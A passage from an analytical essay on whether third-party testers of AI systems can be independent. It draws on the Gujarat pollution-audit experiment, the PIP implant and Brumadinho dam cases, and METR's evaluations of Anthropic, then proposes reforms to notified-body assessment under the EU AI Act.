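Demand did create capacity for testing medical devices, but it took about four years from the law's adoption to reach 20 bodies and about eight to reach 50. This favours extending compulsory testing to new uses in stages, with deadlines that are not postponed, over sending every high-risk system to a notified body at once. Biometric systems are a reasonable first stage because there are fewer of them. The precedent does not show whether machine-learning testers are as easy to train as medical-device assessors, whom the bodies could recruit from an established industry.

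Figures from the first years of AI assessments could settle whether capacity follows demand, if the authorities published them. The most informative would be the time from a complete application to a certificate and the hours assessors spent on each system. If waiting times fell after December 2027 while the hours stayed the same, capacity would be growing to meet demand. If the number of bodies in NANDO grew but waiting times and fees kept rising, the bodies would probably be competing for the same few specialists, and a wider duty to use third-party testing would only raise their pay.

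Legislators would also need to know how many systems a wider duty would cover. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 business AI systems. It found 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent not, and could not decide about the other 40 per cent. The high-risk share of that sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, so the number of assessors needed for the same market could vary threefold.

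## Whether a tester paid by the provider can be independent

A notified body with plenty of qualified assessors may still hesitate to fail a customer. The company that makes the casino cameras chooses the body, pays its fee and can take its next product to a competitor if it disliked the last assessment. The company also knows far more about the cameras than the assessors do. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. The Act forbids a notified body to hold a stake in the system or advise on its design, but it lets the provider choose and pay the body.

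Other pressures favour strictness. A body that certifies a bad product can lose its designation and reputation, and can be ordered to pay damages. Suppose a customer is worth €20,000 in profit to the body and a refusal would drive that customer away half the time, so a refusal costs €10,000 on average. If approving a faulty system could lead to damages of €5 million, the body is financially better off refusing when it thinks the chance of that is above one in 500.

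But the people who make the decision may see it differently. A local office earns the fee this year, while the whole group would pay the damages, perhaps a decade later and partly through its insurer. The damages may also be tiny. A guest whom a camera wrongly identifies as a banned gambler loses an evening and will probably not sue. We need evidence to tell which pressure is stronger, and the best measurement so far comes from Indian factories.

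### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Since 1996, many of them have hired and paid private firms to do the audit. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

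Under the existing system, auditors needed technical degrees and a new licence every two years. They could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and they could lose the licence for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking the required samples and having a laboratory analyse them would usually cost more than that, so some auditors had evidently skipped part of the work.

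The experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
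- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's figures matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. There, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The results for particles from boiler chimneys were worse, with auditors reporting 93 per cent of factories within the limit and the engineers finding 59 per cent above it. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would look plausible.

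Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most.

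Psychologists have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial even if they try. If that fully explained their bias, new pay rules would have changed little.

#### What carries over to AI

The old Gujarat system required auditors to be qualified, rotated them and threatened them with the loss of their licences, but it failed while factories chose and paid their own auditors. The AI Act relies on broadly similar safeguards and does not require rotation. This is a good reason to doubt that rules on staff and ownership are enough by themselves.

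The 29 per cent figure does not apply to European notified bodies. Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than an honest audit cost, and the regulator barely read them. Nothing suggests that notified bodies invent measurements at close to that rate. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

An AI tester can also be lenient without lying, because the draft standards on AI robustness contain no pass marks. Gujarat had a fixed particle limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so an auditor who wanted to please a factory that exceeded it had to record a false number. A notified body could measure a ten-point drop in an AI system's accuracy on blurred images, report it truthfully and accept the provider's argument that the drop is tolerable. Repeating the test would not reveal the leniency, because the reported number would be correct.

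The experiment also doesn't show which of the four parts caused the effect, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no repeat measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers without random assignment. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately, but it doesn't come from the random comparison.

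The regulator also had to be willing to penalise factories, because without penalties honest audit reports would probably have reduced pollution very little. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories that submitted audits had electricity or another utility cut off at least once as a penalty.

### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had assessed the company's quality system and design file since 1997. Its auditors announced each of their eight visits between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually many ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands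 of women had PIP implants. A court in Marseille sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived it along with everyone else. It maintains that it assessed the manufacturer's quality system and documents, as the law required, and that testing the implants was not its job.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the body had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court added that the body's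 work is meant to protect patients, but left it to national law whether they can claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because it saw no warning signs that should have made TÜV Rheinland look further.

French courts ruled both for and against TÜV Rheinland. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, which made compensation possible for some of the women, and litigation continued after that. Although the implants and the certifier were the same, a patient's chance of compensation depended heavily on where she sued.

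None of these rulings established that TÜV Rheinland had ignored the fraud to keep a customer, so PIP is weak evidence that the tester was corrupt. It better illustrates how a tester can miss fraud when it sees only what the manufacturer has prepared for the visit. EU lawmakers drew that conclusion for medical devices, including X-ray software, and their 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act, which applies to the casino cameras, requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones.

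### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at an iron-ore mine owned by Vale near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, killing 270 people. Vale had hired TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary, which had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

Engineers describe a dam's stability with a safety factor, the ratio of its strength to the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. The subsidiary had calculated a factor of 1.09 for the case in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. One of the subsidiary's engineers predicted in a May 2018 email that Vale would press them to sign even if the dam did not pass. According to Brazilian prosecutors, another engineering firm refused that September to declare the dam stable, and Vale turned to TÜV SÜD for the signature.

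In January 2020 the prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and both companies with environmental crimes. Federal courts later took over the case, which has moved slowly. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay the state of Minas Gerais and other public bodies 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, for repairs and compensation. Relatives of the victims and the town of Brumadinho have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich.

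TÜV SÜD says that its declarations complied with Brazilian law and the technical standards of the time, and that it bears no legal responsibility for the collapse. Vale has pointed out that outside specialists had certified the dam, and denies having had any sign of imminent failure.

If the prosecutors are right, one tester refused, the customer found another, and the second tester had reason to know what answer the customer wanted. This is almost exactly the mechanism that critics of commercial certification describe. The figure of 1.09 was not a secret, and the argument was over whether it was enough. A body that assesses AI without agreed thresholds will have many arguments of that kind. The subsidiary earned a modest fee, but the whole TÜV SÜD group has to defend its name.

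Two disasters are still not enough to estimate how often TÜV inspections fail. TÜV companies carry out an enormous number of inspections, and newspapers do not report the successful ones, such as when an inspector takes a faulty lift out of service.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The obvious remedy is to remove the fee, as the AI evaluator METR has already done. METR is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents and is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept a large amount of free use of the companies' models.

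From August to October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

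METR could publish that conclusion freely, but not all of the evidence behind it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered.

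METR was therefore much freer to reach its own conclusions than to publish them. It used that freedom to make two findings that an evaluator trying only to please Anthropic would have left out. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey in it was weak evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

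Because of the redactions, outsiders must take the estimate largely on trust. This matters more than usual because METR reports that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have arrived at 1.5. METR's agreement at least allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know roughly how much they cannot check.

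Other agreements gave the company more control. METR (2026) disclosed that, before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's evaluation, although METR approved the final wording. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

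#### Dependence without a fee

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR is unusually frank about relying on good relationships with the companies. It therefore let any company leave the study without disclosure and objected to redactions only when they seemed important. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but letting companies withdraw silently is more worrying, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when the findings looked bad.

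The companies had no right to approve that report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could decide whether there would be another.

Since October, METR has had what Anthropic calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and share reasoned conclusions about it. Its criteria for evaluators exclude anyone who holds equity in the company.

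Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared this arrangement with bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the bank. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that houses some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. His point about authority is the strongest, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But the record doesn't fully support his conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check, because METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice.

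Authorities can have trouble getting the evidence too. In early December Anthropic declined to give the unredacted report to a committee of the British House of Commons. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but replied that the company could still share them in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

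Under the AI Act, a notified body has a legal right to the provider's documents and data, which METR lacks, and the authority that designated the body can demand its files. But the body depends on fees from the companies it assesses, while METR depends on providers to grant it access. Which dependence is worse probably varies with the case. A provider that dislikes a result can refuse METR access the next year without legal penalty, while a camera maker that needs a certificate must go to one of the notified bodies.

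### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

Having an authority assign the assessor most directly addresses the pressure that the Brumadinho prosecutors describe. If the camera maker could not choose its assessor, the assessor would gain no business from a reputation for leniency. Two competent bodies would be enough, as long as the authority picked between them. However, providers could no longer avoid a slow or clumsy body, and they would need a way to object to an assessor who also worked for a competitor.

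The shortage of notified bodies may have a similar effect for a while, because a body with an 18-month waiting list has little reason to fear losing a customer. The pressure to be lenient would grow as more bodies entered the market and competed, so the first years of AI certification could make testers paid by providers look more independent than they would be under competition.

Article 75(1e) of the AI Act puts the Commission in charge of a few outside assessments. Like the Gujarat experiment, it appears to take the choice of tester away from the provider. But the provider still pays the tester, and the paragraph doesn't require random assignment or repeat tests. With so few cases, nobody is likely to learn much from the results.

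Pooling fees matters less if someone other than the provider chooses the tester and the fee is the same whatever the result. The size of the fee also matters, because a tester paid a flat fee for two weeks' work will do only two weeks' work, even if the system needs six. A pool can also pay for checks on the testers. If an authority repeated one in ten assessments in full, providers would pay about 10 per cent more.

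Repeat tests suit AI fairly well, because a second tester can examine exactly the same version as the first, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. A single comparison proves little, because two honest testers can get different results by luck. If an X-ray program's true accuracy is 95 per cent and each tester tries it on a different set of 1,000 images, their results can easily differ by almost two percentage points. But if one body's figures were on average two points higher than the repeat tests across 20 such programs, luck would be very unlikely to explain the gap. The authority would have to draw both sets of images from the same conditions, and it would need to review the thresholds separately to detect generous ones.

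Surprise inspections can catch a provider that changes its product after certification, as PIP did with its silicone. An AI provider could pass the test with an expensive model and then sell the product with a cheaper one. If the product runs on the customer's own computer, an inspector who has a digital fingerprint of the certified model file can detect the swap in minutes. If it runs on the provider's servers, the inspector needs unannounced access to those servers, because advance notice helped PIP's staff hide the change.

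Liability works in theory, as the €5 million calculation showed, but PIP's patients waited more than a decade for answers that differed between countries. The AI Act leaves it largely to national law whether an injured person can sue a notified body. A uniform EU rule would make the threat of liability more credible. It would help most with products such as diagnostic software, where one mistake can do great and provable harm, but would do little for the casino guest. Very heavy liability could also make notified bodies refuse sound but unfamiliar systems.

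Publishing test results is the least expensive option. The Act does not require a notified body to publish its test report, so buyers can't easily see whether one body accepts weaker results than another. The authority would receive the full report, while a public version could give the exact version tested, the thresholds, the results and a list of what the provider had removed, as METR's agreement allowed. Some material should stay private, such as working attacks and test images that a provider could use for training. Refusal totals contain no such secrets, and notified bodies already have to report refusals to the authorities. The authorities could publish how many systems each body assessed, how many it refused and how many passed only after the provider had fixed a fault.
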